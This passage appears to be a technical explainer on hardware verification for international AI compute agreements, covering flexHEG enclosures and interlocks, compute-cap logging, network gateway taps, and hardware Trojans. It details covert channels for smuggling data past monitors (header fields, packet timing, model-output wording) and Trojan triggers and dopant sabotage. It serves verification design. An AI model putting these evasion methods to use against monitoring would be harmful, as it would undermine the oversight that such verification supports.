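Software and firmware would be the quickest options, but both would make the parties depend on the vendor again. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors in each GPU, and one of them can access everything in the GPU, including its memory. With new firmware, that processor could serve as an excellent guarantee processor, but a state that distrusts Nvidia would also see it as an ideal place for a backdoor.

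Petrie and Aarne prefer to put a retrofitted device where the accelerator's data already have to pass. The device could instead plug into a spare slot in the server and read the accelerator's memory from there, but they warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify the readings as they pass through other components.

### The enclosure

How strong the enclosure has to be depends on whether the device only reports or also enforces limits. If it only reports, inspectors just need to be able to see signs of tampering later, because a state that wants to stay in the agreement has to avoid leaving any. Seals and cameras might be enough. If the device must also limit what the chip can do in future, the enclosure has to destroy the chip before anyone can remove the device. Otherwise, a state could openly leave the agreement, cut the devices off its chips and keep using them.

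One way to detect a break-in is to run a long, winding conductor through the walls of the enclosure and keep measuring its electrical properties. Drilling through the wall changes the measurement, and a circuit then erases the secret keys. Alternatively, the device can derive its key from small irregularities in the wall, so a damaged wall no longer yields the right key. This needs no battery, but calculating the key can take seconds, which may be too slow to stop an attack already under way.

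Destroying the accelerator requires stronger measures. Charged capacitors could send a surge of voltage through it, and engineers could add them to existing hardware. Fuses spread throughout the chip would be harder to bypass but would need a new chip design. The 2024 memo also mentions nanothermite, a material that burns very hot. An attacker might cut the power first, so one version ignites the material when power fails. A long enough power cut could therefore destroy the chip, a risk few data-centre owners would want.

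Small security processors already use similar enclosures. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and the company Private Machines sold four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. Accelerators are harder to enclose because they can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which air or coolant has to carry through the enclosure wall.

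Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably get through even the best current enclosures. The damage would depend on how much it costs to break into each device, which they say is hard to estimate. Opening one enclosure may be enough to steal a model, but a secret training run could require opening thousands.

Technicians who open an enclosure to make repairs could also tamper with the hardware inside, and large clusters can need repairs often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, more than eight a day, and attributed 78 percent of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Owners could seal in spare accelerators and leave broken ones in place, but they would have to buy hardware that sits idle until others fail.

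### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne call a flexHEG component an interlock if all data and instructions for the accelerator must pass through it. They suggest building one from the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the cluster's network. Current controllers handle up to 800 gigabits per second and include encryption circuits. Operators can also replace them, and Amazon puts its own in servers with Nvidia accelerators. Amazon's Nitro system already uses network cards to isolate customers' virtual machines from each other.

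Incoming data arrive encrypted. The interlock decrypts them, keeps what it needs for its log and passes them to the accelerator. When the accelerator sends out a result, the interlock logs and encrypts it so that only approved recipients can read it. The interlocks in a cluster set up this encryption in seven steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor picks out its own recipients from the declaration.
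3. It gets their public keys, either from an outside authority that approves the cluster or from a table stored in the device.
4. It creates a random session key and loads it into its encryption circuits.
5. It encrypts the session key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key and, if the rules require it, check that the sender has approval.
7. They load the key into their own circuits and can then read the sender's data.

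An undeclared accelerator can't join because it never receives a key. This has much the same effect as RAND's fixed set, but the operator can form a new cluster without rewiring. The design uses one session key per sender because accelerators often send the same data to many others. As a result, anyone who breaks into one device can read what its partners send and perhaps impersonate them.

Encrypting everything takes computing power. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that encrypting an H100's traffic to the wider network, at 128 gigabytes per second, would take computation equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity. The figure is about 3 percent for the much faster links between neighbouring accelerators, and about 11 percent for all traffic to and from the chip's memory. Dedicated circuits could reduce this load.

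These figures help explain why the network interface is an attractive place for an interlock. But in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over separate fast links that bypass the network interface, so an interlock there can monitor what enters and leaves the rack but not what the GPUs inside send each other. The two sides would have to either put the whole rack in one enclosure and treat it as a single large accelerator, or add interlocks to the fast links too.

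Petrie and Aarne say that an interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. Because the interlock controls the keys and records the traffic, the Verifier no longer has to rely on the accelerator's own report of which other chips it worked with. The Verifier therefore places much of its trust in the accelerator's links instead of the accelerator itself, although the interlock and the accelerator still share an enclosure.

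### From the log to a rule

The two sides need a way to judge from a log whether the owner followed the rules. The simplest method is to let human auditors read the log, but this would show them how the owner builds models. A guarantee processor could instead classify jobs automatically by their power use and communication patterns. It would make mistakes, and an owner whose harmless job looked suspicious might have to reveal the job to resolve the suspicion. A third option is to let developers use the chips only through approved software that can't carry out forbidden jobs.

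Petrie and Aarne think the method most worth a big research effort is to have the software declare every operation as it happens. The guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the declared operations and joins the declarations into a compute graph, a map of which data went into which result. It can then check the graph against the rules without showing it to anyone. But if each accelerator's declarations take up 10 kilobytes per second, a cluster of 100,000 adds a gigabyte to the graph every second. No single device could store it for long, so the devices would have to check it together.

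### A cap on training compute

Some rules need only a summary of the graph. Suppose two states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Petrie and Aarne propose roughly this procedure:

1. Before the run, the operator switches off every accelerator for long enough to clear its memory. Each interlock then starts a session with a new identification number and a count of zero.
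2. The interlock counts the operations its accelerator performs.
3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its full log, which lists every session that could have contributed to the data and the count for each.
4. The receiving interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. If a session is already there, it keeps the higher count.
5. When the finished weights leave the cluster, a guarantee processor adds up the counts and signs a certificate saying that the total was below 10²⁶. The exact number can stay private.

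The separate counts prevent double counting. Say accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries of 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, the total is the correct 3,000.

The procedure also stops an owner from lowering the total by withholding some chips' reports, because the log travels with the data and the weights carry an entry for every chip that helped produce them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the cap after 29 days. If the device can also enforce the cap, it then blocks further work.

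A log with a million entries takes about 30 megabytes. Sending it at 100 gigabytes per second takes 0.3 milliseconds. That delay hardly matters before a transfer of several gigabytes, but it would slow down a cluster that exchanges many small messages. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could combine the counts of whole groups.

An owner might also try to evade the cap on operations by stopping a run just below it, disguising the partly trained weights as ordinary training data, and feeding them into a "new" run. The interlock could block outside data unless an auditor has inspected the data and confirmed their hash. It could also accept only data whose hash was recorded at least three months earlier. Reaching 10²⁷ operations in steps of 10²⁶ would then require more than two years of waiting.

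The second step is the weakest. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the interlock could get its count from the accelerator's own counters, the instructions it receives or its power use. A suspicious Verifier wouldn't rely on the counters, and the other two are only indirect measures if the chip might not follow its instructions. The Verifier could instead assume that each accelerator runs at top speed whenever it is switched on. If the top speed were 10¹⁵ operations per second, this would overstate the operations in the example run by a factor of two and a half. The owner would lose part of its allowance, but it could no longer use a false counter to cheat.

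The certificate also needs a signature that both states accept. Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring the devices' manufacture publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so that anyone can compare the tables. A vendor acting alone under secret orders could then no longer add an extra key unnoticed.

### Prototypes

The 2024 memo rated the technologies it needed between 2 and 6 on the nine-step scale of technical readiness, where 2 is little more than an idea and 6 is a prototype tested in realistic conditions. The goal was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month as the memo, reported that a proof of concept was under way. It used off-the-shelf parts and cost less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor, and its builders didn't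 intend it to meet all the security requirements.

By April 2025 a flexHEG prototype was using detailed power measurements. These can show that a chip is busy and suggest what kind of job it is running, but they don't show which accelerators contributed to a model. Identifying those accelerators requires a working interlock and encrypted clusters, both of which Petrie and Aarne were still presenting as proposals.

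### Whether the owner can trust the device

Dalrymple's concept was meant to satisfy the chip's owner as well as the governments. The device would enforce public rules by itself without reporting to anyone, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. The rules would also restrict future rules, so that no later update could make the device report on its owner.

Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded in 2025 that at least the first versions could not meet this condition. A device can't determine from a computation whether someone searching for software flaws wants to repair or exploit them. Constraining future rules would require an exact definition of "backdoor" or "phoning home". It would also require a bottom layer of firmware with no mistakes from the start, since nobody could ever change that layer.

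The 2024 memo expected flexHEG to remove the need for chip registries and even human inspections. Eight months later, Aarne and Petrie wanted both, because nobody could yet assume that the enclosures were tamper-proof. Inspections require a registry because inspectors can't examine a random sample of devices without knowing who has them.

The remaining part of the original condition is that the device only verifies. The owner decides which signed statements to send, and nobody can force an update on the device. A government could still demand the statements by law, but the owner would see exactly what they contained.

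### A shared target

If both states use the same device, a flaw in it threatens both. Each state's experts also know the design in detail, and some may have helped to create it. Petrie and Aarne describe a state steering the design towards an enclosure vulnerable to a particular kind of laser attack. They admit that such weaknesses may be very hard to rule out. A saboteur could also use the device to shut down the accelerators on a signal, or to cause small errors that slowly ruin research, much as the Stuxnet malware damaged Iranian centrifuges.

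In 2024 Petrie and colleagues answered that the extra processor would also remove some existing dangers. The enclosure blocks physical attacks that accelerators are now exposed to, and the interlock could stop suspicious instructions before they reach the chip. The device can work without an internet connection. The 2025 design also separates the self-destruct circuit from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This addresses the fear of remote destruction well, but because the guarantee processor can block jobs, someone could still make it block permitted ones.

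Aarne and Petrie would protect production by having representatives of both sides watch the factories, sending chips to randomly chosen test sites, and thoroughly examining about one finished device in a thousand. If a saboteur slips in 1,000 bad devices, there is a 63 percent chance that the sample includes at least one, so sampling offers real protection against a large hidden training run. It offers little against model theft, because one bad device may be enough to steal a model and the chance of sampling it is only 0.1 percent. Random delivery makes theft harder, since the saboteur can't choose which data centre gets the device.

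### Who writes the rules

A device that enforces rules gives power to whoever can change them. Petrie and Aarne's main safeguard is that the device accepts an update only if enough of the parties have signed it, say four out of five states. Important changes could need more signatures than small ones.

In 2024 Petrie and colleagues also argued that governments already have cruder ways to control computing. A government could let only licensed cloud companies buy powerful chips and require those companies to monitor their customers. The argument is a fair reply to fears about a state's power over its own citizens, but it is weaker between rival states, because neither the United States nor China can now block work on chips that the other designed and made at home.

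If an update needs both states' signatures, either state can veto it. If the devices also require regular updates to keep running, for example every three months, a state could shut down its rival's data centres, along with its own, by refusing to sign. The proposed remedy is a permanent fallback that lets chips run without new signatures, but only in small clusters. Petrie and Aarne concede that nobody could repair a security flaw in this fallback without the users' cooperation, and that the cluster limit is hard to set. It must be strict enough to give the rules force but generous enough to weaken the veto substantially.

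Aarne and Petrie describe an even worse case. One state secretly finds a way to free all its chips from the rules, then refuses to sign the update that would close the gap, while its rival's chips stay bound. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to major states.

They think agreements based only on verification are less exposed to this danger. A state could leave at any time, but once the other side noticed, it would be free to respond at once with its own chips.

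## Leaving the accelerators untrusted and securing their links

The third approach lets the Prover use any accelerators, with any firmware and any hidden flaws, and puts recorders on the cables that connect the cluster to the outside world. If everything that leaves the cluster has to match a declared job, the Prover can't get the results of an undeclared job out, which makes a secret training run of little use.

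Recording traffic also takes much simpler circuits than AI arithmetic does. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that twelve copies of a standard hashing circuit could process about 410 gigabits per second and would use roughly 13 percent of a mid-range FPGA that costs about $4,000. Engineers can check a circuit of that size far more thoroughly than a modern GPU.

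The main advantage is that the two states never have to trust the same chip. Each state supplies its own chips and uses simple optical parts to check what the rival's chips send. The two states don't need a joint design team or a shared factory, and neither can shut down the other's data centre by refusing to sign an update. Cankaya recommends that researchers put much less effort into processors that two rival states can both trust. He notes that nuclear arms controllers tried for three decades to build such electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

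The price is that recorders can't stop a forbidden job, as a flexHEG device could. They only provide evidence for an audit afterwards.

### Where the gateway sits

The most detailed design of this kind is the Secure Gateway Device, which Cankaya and colleagues propose placing on the frontend network. A customer's question to a chatbot reaches the data centre encrypted. The operator's equipment decrypts it at the edge, and switches carry the readable text to a server. The gateway sits between the decryption point and the switches, so the question passes through it on the way in and the answer on the way out. A large data centre would need many gateways working in parallel.

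Some data centres also encrypt their internal traffic. The gateway then hashes the encrypted data, and the Prover keeps the keys so that an auditor can decrypt the record later. Cankaya points out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that this doesn't work if the keys never leave a trusted execution environment. Keeping the keys there lets a bank, for example, rent a GPU without trusting the cloud company, but it also prevents the company from showing an auditor what the GPU did. He expects this conflict to grow as Nvidia extends encryption to more of its links, though most frontier AI chips still exchange data unencrypted.

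The design depends on the cluster having no other way to communicate, so guards and sensors have to rule out hidden cables and radio transmitters. It also does not restrict incoming data. A customer's photo or a long prompt could contain secret instructions for the cluster, and the gateway would record them and let them through. Cankaya and colleagues concentrate on preventing the cluster's answer from getting out.

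### Rewriting the headers

The cluster sends its answer to the customer in packets, each of which has a payload (a piece of the answer) and a header (addresses and other delivery information). The sender can choose some parts of the header freely. For example, a server that opens a new connection picks a port number, typically from 28,232 options. Each choice can convey almost 15 bits, so a server that opened 1,000 connections per second could smuggle out about 160 megabytes a day in port numbers alone.

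A later audit wouldn't catch messages hidden in packet headers because the hashes cover only the payload. The hashes exclude headers because operators rarely keep them for long, and losing even one random number from a header would make it impossible to reproduce a hash that included it. The gateway therefore has to remove hidden messages from the headers as the packets pass through.

The part that does this, called an active warden, sets unused padding to zero and replaces the freely chosen fields with new values. It also keeps a table of the changes so that replies still reach the right connection. For instance, if it raises a connection's first sequence number by 5,000, it has to add 5,000 to every later one and subtract 5,000 from the acknowledgements that come back.

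The new values can't follow a simple rule, because an outsider who can predict them may be able to hijack the connection. But whoever chose the random values could hide messages in them. The two parties therefore generate them together:

1. Each party's device picks a random number and gives the other a hash of it.
2. Once both have the hashes, they reveal the numbers. Neither can change its number now without breaking its hash.
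3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ. If the Prover's number begins 1011 and the Verifier's begins 0110, the result begins 1101.

The result is random if at least one party chose its number at random. The party that reveals its number second can work out the result early, but if it dislikes the result, it can only refuse to continue, which the other party would notice. The devices prepare long lists of these numbers in advance so that no packet has to wait, and they use the numbers in strict order. Both parties also receive a copy of the rewritten traffic and can check that the warden used the right number in each field.

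### Re-timing and hashing

A server could also send a secret in the gaps between packets, with a short gap for 0 and a long one for 1. The warden prevents this by holding packets briefly and sending them on a fixed schedule. Because it sends them with a new light signal, it also removes anything the server may have hidden in the brightness or polarisation of the old one. Cankaya and colleagues give 10 milliseconds as an example holding time. A customer would hardly notice this delay, since a chatbot usually takes 10 to 100 milliseconds to produce each token (a word or part of a word).

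The Prover can also send a message through the order of packets, because it controls thousands of connections at once and can decide which one sends first. To prevent this, the warden would give each connection a fixed place in the order and a fixed number of packets per interval.

A separate hash processor then computes one hash for each group of payloads. The groups need to be large enough that the Verifier can't guess their contents and use the hash to confirm the guess. Some chat services send one token per packet, and a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. If the rest of the packet were predictable, the Verifier could hash all 200,000 possible packets and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could, within a month, guess sequences of up to about seven tokens by trying only the 1,000 most likely continuations at each step. They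 suggest putting at least ten tokens in a packet or hashing about 100 packets together.

Very large groups are hard to audit. If one hash covered a month of traffic, an auditor would have to replay the whole month to check it. A group can also contain packets from more than one answer, so the Prover has to keep an index of what went into each hash. For example, a group of 150 packets might contain all 120 packets of one answer and the first 30 of the next.

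The gateway sends the Verifier the hashes but not the times it computed them, because a corrupt device could hide a message in the last few digits of a precise timestamp. Instead, each party records when each hash arrives.

### Checks on the Verifier's link

The Prover now has reason to worry about a leak, because the Verifier's hash processor has just read a customer's answer and is connected to a fibre-optic cable that leads out of the building.

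A passive optical splitter deals with most of this risk. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that some light crosses from one to the other. It has no chip and needs no power. Placed on the outgoing cable, it sends one copy of the signal to the Verifier and another to the Prover. The Prover has the original packets, so it can compute the same hashes and compare them. Any given data have only one correct hash, so even a fully compromised hash processor couldn't hide a message in the hashes without causing a mismatch.

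The hash processor could still vary the timing or brightness of its signal. The Prover therefore adds a re-timer, which converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits onward with a new laser on its own schedule. But the Prover's re-timer could replace the real hashes with false ones. To detect this, a second splitter after the re-timer sends a copy of the re-timer's output back to the hash processor, which compares it with the hashes it originally sent.

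When the hash processor finds a mismatch, it needs a way to raise an alarm that the Prover can't block and the Verifier can't use to steal data. Cankaya lists this as an open question. A corrupt device can send one bit by deliberately failing or not failing at a certain moment, so he proposes that the two parties agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if there are more.

The Verifier also has to send messages into the building, for instance to request a hash to audit. Cankaya would use a one-way link, or data diode, to make sure nothing comes back by the same route. The laser is only at the sending end and the light detector only at the receiving end. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The Prover can put splitters on both sides of the isolator and look for any signal travelling the wrong way.

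He applies the same cross-checks to the closed environment where the parties examine the audited records. Each party's computer produces its own verdict, and a result leaves the environment only if the verdicts agree.

### Who has to trust which part

| Component | Who relies on it | What protects the other party |
|---|---|---|
| Splitters, isolators and one-way links | Both | Both can inspect them and take samples to a laboratory |
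| Active warden | Neither party has to rely on it blindly | Both compare its output with the jointly generated numbers |
| Random number generators | Each party relies on its own | One honest generator is enough to make the result random |
| Hash processor | Verifier | The Prover recomputes the hashes |
| Re-timer for the hashes | Prover | The Verifier's hash processor compares the hashes before and after |
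| Stored traffic records | Neither | A changed record no longer matches its hash |
| Walls, guards and sensors | Both | Both help to choose and watch them |

The splitters and one-way links are easier to inspect than a chip because they contain no logic. An inspector can examine a fused fibre under a microscope. If that isn't enough, the parties can install the parts so that an inspector can remove any one of them without warning and have a laboratory take it apart.

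The warden is a harder case. Both parties can easily check the numbers it writes into the headers, but slight variations in its laser's brightness are much harder to spot. The Verifier would therefore probably want to supply the laser that sends traffic out of the cluster.

Trusting only one's own chips is also difficult, because a device that reads fast optical signals needs a sophisticated processor just to turn light into bits. Cankaya says that securing the supply chain of such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even if only one state has to trust them. Yet he wants states to be able to deploy a system within weeks or months using ordinary parts. He suggests building each tap from several small devices with different suppliers and comparing their results. This would make sabotage much harder, but it does not meet his own rule about chips made at home.

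### Bounding unexplained information

A 2026 proposal, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, uses the same basic idea but expresses the goal as a quantity. The Prover's computing nodes are isolated, and all their traffic must pass through a "verifier interlock", which records commitments to the encrypted traffic. Occasionally, the Verifier picks an output at random, and the Prover must show that a permitted computation can predict it well from the recorded inputs. A better prediction leaves less room in the output for the results of undeclared work.

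A short calculation shows why. Suppose a replay of the declared model gives each token in an answer a probability of 99 percent. For an answer of 1,000 tokens, the unexplained information is

1,000 × log₂(1 / 0.99) ≈ 14.5 bits.

The probabilities of all answers can't add up to more than one, so at most 2^14.5, or about 23,000, answers can be as probable as this one. A cheat limited to these answers can convey at most 14.5 bits by choosing among them. If the replay gave each token a probability of only 50 percent, the limit would be 1,000 bits. A declared model that usually leaves many plausible next words would therefore allow a lot of leakage, unless the Prover also has to fix in advance the random numbers the model uses to pick its words.

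The gateway needs this kind of check too, because its warden leaves payloads unchanged, so a cheat could hide a message in the wording of an answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) uses a similar comparison with a replay to detect servers that smuggle out model weights this way. In both designs, the amount that can leak depends largely on how closely a replay matches the original computation.

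The gateway normally sits where the traffic is readable, so the Prover needs many checks on the hash processor. The verifier interlock records encrypted traffic instead, so a corrupt interlock would have much less to steal. However, Cankaya and colleagues point out that a Prover free to choose its encryption keys could hide messages in them. They suggest generating the keys jointly, as with the port numbers. An interlock for encrypted traffic would also need a way to prevent such hidden messages.

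The perimeter may also differ, since the gateway surrounds a whole cluster and the interlock surrounds isolated nodes. If each node were a single server, an owner training a model on thousands of servers would have to send the heavy traffic between them through interlocks. The interlock is therefore easiest to use for inference, or with nodes large enough to hold a whole job.

Only the Verifier has to trust the verifier interlock, unlike the interlock in the flexHEG design, which both states have to trust because it decrypts the data next to the accelerator and can block a job. The proposal offers three options for the replay: a Prover's computer in an enclosure the Verifier controls, a Verifier's computer in an enclosure the Prover controls, or a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing beyond what it proves.

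James Petrie, who helped design flexHEG, is now working both on hardware that only one party trusts and on hardware that both parties trust, according to his Oxford AIGI profile, *James Petrie*.

### Why the frontend comes first

The frontend carries the most meaningful data in the smallest volume. Instructions, customers' questions and finished answers all cross it, and if the perimeter holds, they can't enter or leave the cluster any other way.

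Cankaya estimates the volume of output from a unit of 256 Nvidia GPUs that runs a chatbot. Based on speeds published by the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, he calculates that the unit would produce about 385,000 tokens per second. He allows a generous 250 bytes per token because many services wrap each token in a block of formatting. The total is just under 0.8 gigabits per second, which a cheap network card can handle. The unit's backend links to other units could carry about 200 terabits per second, more than 200,000 times as much.

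The frontend also tolerates delay better. A customer won't notice an extra 10 milliseconds, but accelerators that exchange intermediate results thousands of times a minute would spend much of their time waiting if each exchange took that much longer. A warden that holds and rewrites every packet is therefore practical only at the frontend.

Still, a frontend tap prevents results from leaving the cluster but doesn't prevent secret work inside it. The result of a long computation may be as short as a yes or no, and might fit through any remaining gap. A state could also secretly train a model and leave the weights in the cluster. They would never cross the frontend, but the state could use them as soon as it left the agreement.

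The records offer some protection against this. If the declared jobs account for nearly all the computing the chips could have done, little capacity was left for anything else. But Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover can inflate its declarations, for example by claiming to have run a job more often than it did, or by declaring an inference job whose answers it can work out with less computing than it declares. They think the hardest trick to detect is declaring a program full of pointless calculations and never running it.

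The Verifier could also erase anything the owner might be hiding by filling a machine's memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. Storing all the random data leaves no room for a secret model. The Verifier also times the replies, because fetching the data from another machine takes longer. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a whole pod of servers, and hours for its built-in drives. Experiments are at an early stage, and as far as he knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

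### What backend taps add for training

For inference, the parties can draw the perimeter around a pod of a few hundred accelerators, because the pod holds the whole model and only prompts, responses and some files need to cross the perimeter. In a large training run, many pods constantly exchange weight updates, so the parties have to draw the perimeter around the entire cluster or monitor the links between pods.

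One of the backend's two parts is the storage network, which carries datasets to the accelerators and finished or half-finished weights back to the drives. A tap there would show which models the owner loaded, which data it used and when it saved its progress. This could expose secret training on a cluster whose owner has declared only inference. Cankaya thinks taps could hash all of this traffic because it comes in short bursts, and several pods could share one bank of hash processors.

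The compute network, which links the accelerators, carries too much data to record in full. Cankaya would put a splitter on every link between the pods and use an optical switch to select one link at a time at random. Recording one ten-thousandth of the traffic would produce about 20 gigabits per second, which he expects a single FPGA to handle. If 1 percent of the traffic belonged to a secret run and the Verifier checked 300 random samples, the Verifier would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one piece of that run's traffic.

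Each sample contains a large table of numbers that practically identifies the computation it came from. The Prover would label its transfers with the job, the training step and the layer of the model. The Verifier could then have part of the declared run replayed to see whether it produces the same numbers. Hashes alone may not work, because the Prover can't store all the traffic and even a tiny rounding difference in the replay would produce a different hash. The tap might have to store the samples themselves, which would keep valuable data about the model in a device the Verifier relies on.

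Splitters also weaken the signal. Cankaya expects that diverting even 10 percent of the light would measurably increase the number of failing links across a large data centre, because some links already have little light to spare. Diverting 5 percent does less harm but gives the tap a signal that is harder to read. Splitters also don't work on copper cables, which connect the GPUs in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. To tap those, the Verifier would need special chips and help from the companies that make them, so it would again be relying on the vendor.

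As these groups of closely linked chips grow, more of the work happens inside a single group, where taps on the links between groups can't record it. Google's TPU pods can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, enough for an entire frontier training run, so a tap between pods might record none of the run. Cankaya concludes that taps on the frontend and storage networks will become more important.

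When Naci Cankaya posted his system overview on the forum LessWrong, one reader asked whether the system would mean banning training across several sites, since data leaving one site might go to chips that nobody monitors. The reader suggested monitoring every site in the run and requiring the hash of any data leaving one site to match the hash of data arriving at another. The gateways at both ends would have to divide the data into the same groups for the hashes to match.

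Verifiers may be able to rule out large training runs without looking at the backend in such detail. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference jobs are naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training jobs cannot be. Roughly, each inference answer depends only on a fixed model and a small amount of input, whereas every training step builds on all the earlier ones. The paper proposes protocols for checking whether a data centre's work is compartmentalized, so that developers could keep running inference without revealing confidential information.

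### Precedents and prototypes

Stock exchanges already record network traffic in a setting where some participants want to hide what they do. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, has used 60 FPGA-based devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and European rules require such records. Vendors sell similar equipment for links of up to 400 gigabits per second. For classified networks, the German company Infodas makes an FPGA-based network card approved for German, EU and NATO material up to "secret".

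These examples are good evidence that FPGAs can record fast traffic reliably under legal scrutiny, but much weaker evidence that they would work between parties that distrust each other. The exchange chose its own equipment and can rely on it, and the German military doesn't have to convince a rival that its network cards can be trusted.

The most advanced active warden that Cankaya knows of is NetWarden, which researchers at Rice University built from a programmable network switch. It can track 200,000 connections at once, but its users have to trust the switch. For a treaty, he would want a warden built directly into the circuits of an FPGA, which nobody has made yet.

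TrustGuard is probably the closest precedent for checking a machine's output before release. A small chip called a sentry repeats an untrusted processor's arithmetic and holds back its output until the results agree. The designers tested TrustGuard in simulation and built a prototype sentry on an FPGA in only 3,543 lines of hardware code. Their work supports the claim that a simple chip can check a complicated one, though again everyone has to trust the sentry.

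The Secure Gateway Device exists only as a specification and a simulation. Cankaya and colleagues wrote the simulation in Python, and it processed about 39 megabits per second. A single 100-gigabit link, a typical size at the edge of a data centre, is more than 2,500 times as fast. The gap is probably not a serious obstacle, since Python is slow and both NetWarden and commercial taps run at such speeds. It is less certain whether the parts would work together if a skilled attacker targeted the points where they connect, and no independent team has yet attacked a working device.

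Cankaya and colleagues think a useful first demonstration would need only one AI server, one gateway built from an FPGA and one server for checking the records. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* also includes a plan for a prototype. The engineering firm Amodo says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is building verification tools but needs governments and companies to tell it which claims matter most. Amodo has compared different types of network tap and is now investigating whether splitters work on the fastest backend links.

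## Whether rival states can establish that a chip is clean

Petrie and Aarne want a small processor that two rival states can both rely on, but Cankaya advises researchers not to count on one. They disagree mainly about whether inspectors can satisfy both states that a chip contains no hardware Trojan. Failing to find a Trojan doesn't prove that a chip is clean, because a capable saboteur would choose one that the known methods miss.

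A typical Trojan has a trigger, which keeps it inactive until some rare event, and a payload, which does the damage. *VeriChat* (2026), which presents an AI assistant for checking chip designs, gives an example in which an encryption block works normally until it receives three particular bytes in a row. The block then leaks its secret key through the output for a status light over eight clock cycles. There are 256³, or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of three bytes, so a test with a million random bytes has only about a 6 percent chance of triggering the Trojan. If the trigger were 16 bytes long, random testing would almost certainly miss it.

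### What an attacker could change at each stage

The survey *Ten years of hardware Trojans* covers attacks by a company's own designers, suppliers of licensed design blocks, makers of design software, factories and distributors. With masks and packaging added, the main openings are these:

| Stage | What an attacker could change | What could reveal it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed blocks | A supplier hides extra logic in a ready-made part of the design | Code review, simulation and mathematical proofs | Suppliers disclose little about their blocks, and proofs become harder as designs grow |
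| Design tools | Doctored software adds circuits while it produces the layout | A comparison of the layout with the source code | The two look completely different |
| Masks | Someone edits the patterns that the factory prints | Microscope images of finished chips | Parts with different functions can look the same |
| Fabrication | The factory alters the chemistry of the silicon or the thickness of the wires | Specialised microscopy and electrical measurements | Covering a whole chip is slow and costly |
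| Packaging | Someone puts a different or additional chip in the package | X-rays, or opening a sample of packages | A substitute can look like the original |
| Delivery | Someone exchanges a good device for a bad one | Signed records, fingerprints and random samples | Inspectors can't open every device |

Every inspection needs something to compare the chip with. Microscope images can show that a factory followed the layout, but this comparison won't reveal a Trojan that a designer hid in the source code, because the layout will contain it too. Checking the layout against the source code is hard because the design software produces a vast number of tiny circuits and places them wherever they fit best. Baker and colleagues list this check among the problems researchers still have to solve.

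Signed records have a similar weakness. *Silicon Provenance*, from the trade association SEMI, describes a digital record that follows a chip from raw wafer to finished device. This record makes it harder to swap a chip on its way to the customer. But a factory that built in a Trojan would sign the bad chips just as it signs good ones.

A chip design company can ordinarily check its factory's work, because the two usually have separate interests. But a rival state has to assume that several companies in the supply chain might collude. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, examines this threat.

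### Trojans that leave the layout unchanged

Factories make transistors by adding small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon. The dopants determine how each region conducts electricity. A factory can leave a transistor permanently on or off by changing the dopants, without adding a circuit or moving a wire.

Suppose such a change fixed 96 of the 128 random bits from which a chip makes its secret keys. After the usual scrambling, the keys would still look random. But anyone who knew the fixed bits would have to try only 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities, which a modern computer can do quickly.

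Researchers have demonstrated dopant Trojans, and Cankaya is a little too pessimistic in calling them nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out that some electron-microscope techniques make differences in dopants visible, though they expect uniformly good images of this kind to be costly and difficult to get across a whole chip. An inspector who knows where to look therefore has a reasonable chance of finding a dopant Trojan, but a saboteur won't disclose its location.

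Dorschel and colleagues studied a simpler kind of sabotage that needs no change to the chemistry. Designers build most digital chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do one simple operation. An attacker with access to the layout files could replace a few cells with others of the same size, and the researchers asked whether an inspector could see the difference.

Dorschel and colleagues used electron-microscope images of four chips, which Puschner and colleagues had made public in 2023. The chips came from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations of manufacturing, where a smaller number generally means smaller transistors. For each type of cell, Dorschel and colleagues aligned 50 examples and recorded the positions of the tiny vertical connections. Combining the examples removed most of the flaws in individual images. They then compared all pairs of cells that had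 the same width but different functions.

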